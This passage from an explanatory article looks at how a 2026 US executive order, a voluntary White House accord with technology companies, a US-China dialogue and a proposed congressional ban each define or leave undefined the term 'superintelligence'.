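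*What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis of the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that for now the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in an existing federal law. That law covers machines that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for goals that people have set. Spam filters, MYCIN and Deep Blue would all qualify under the order, although Deep Blue falls far short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

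On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. The companies promised to monitor their models, check their own controls, bring in outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the process. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a detailed summary by another law firm, mentions no definition of super intelligence. The accord instead names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor, so in practice it resembles the companies' own frameworks.

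Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day. Neither government seems to have published a definition with its announcement.

Others still use "superintelligence" in roughly Bostrom's sense. In December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) defined it as models that exceed human-level intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, wanted to ban it. The executive order's meaning is broad enough that a ban based on it would also apply to spam filters.

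The order gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a definition for Congress to consider. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and none seems to have appeared by early December.
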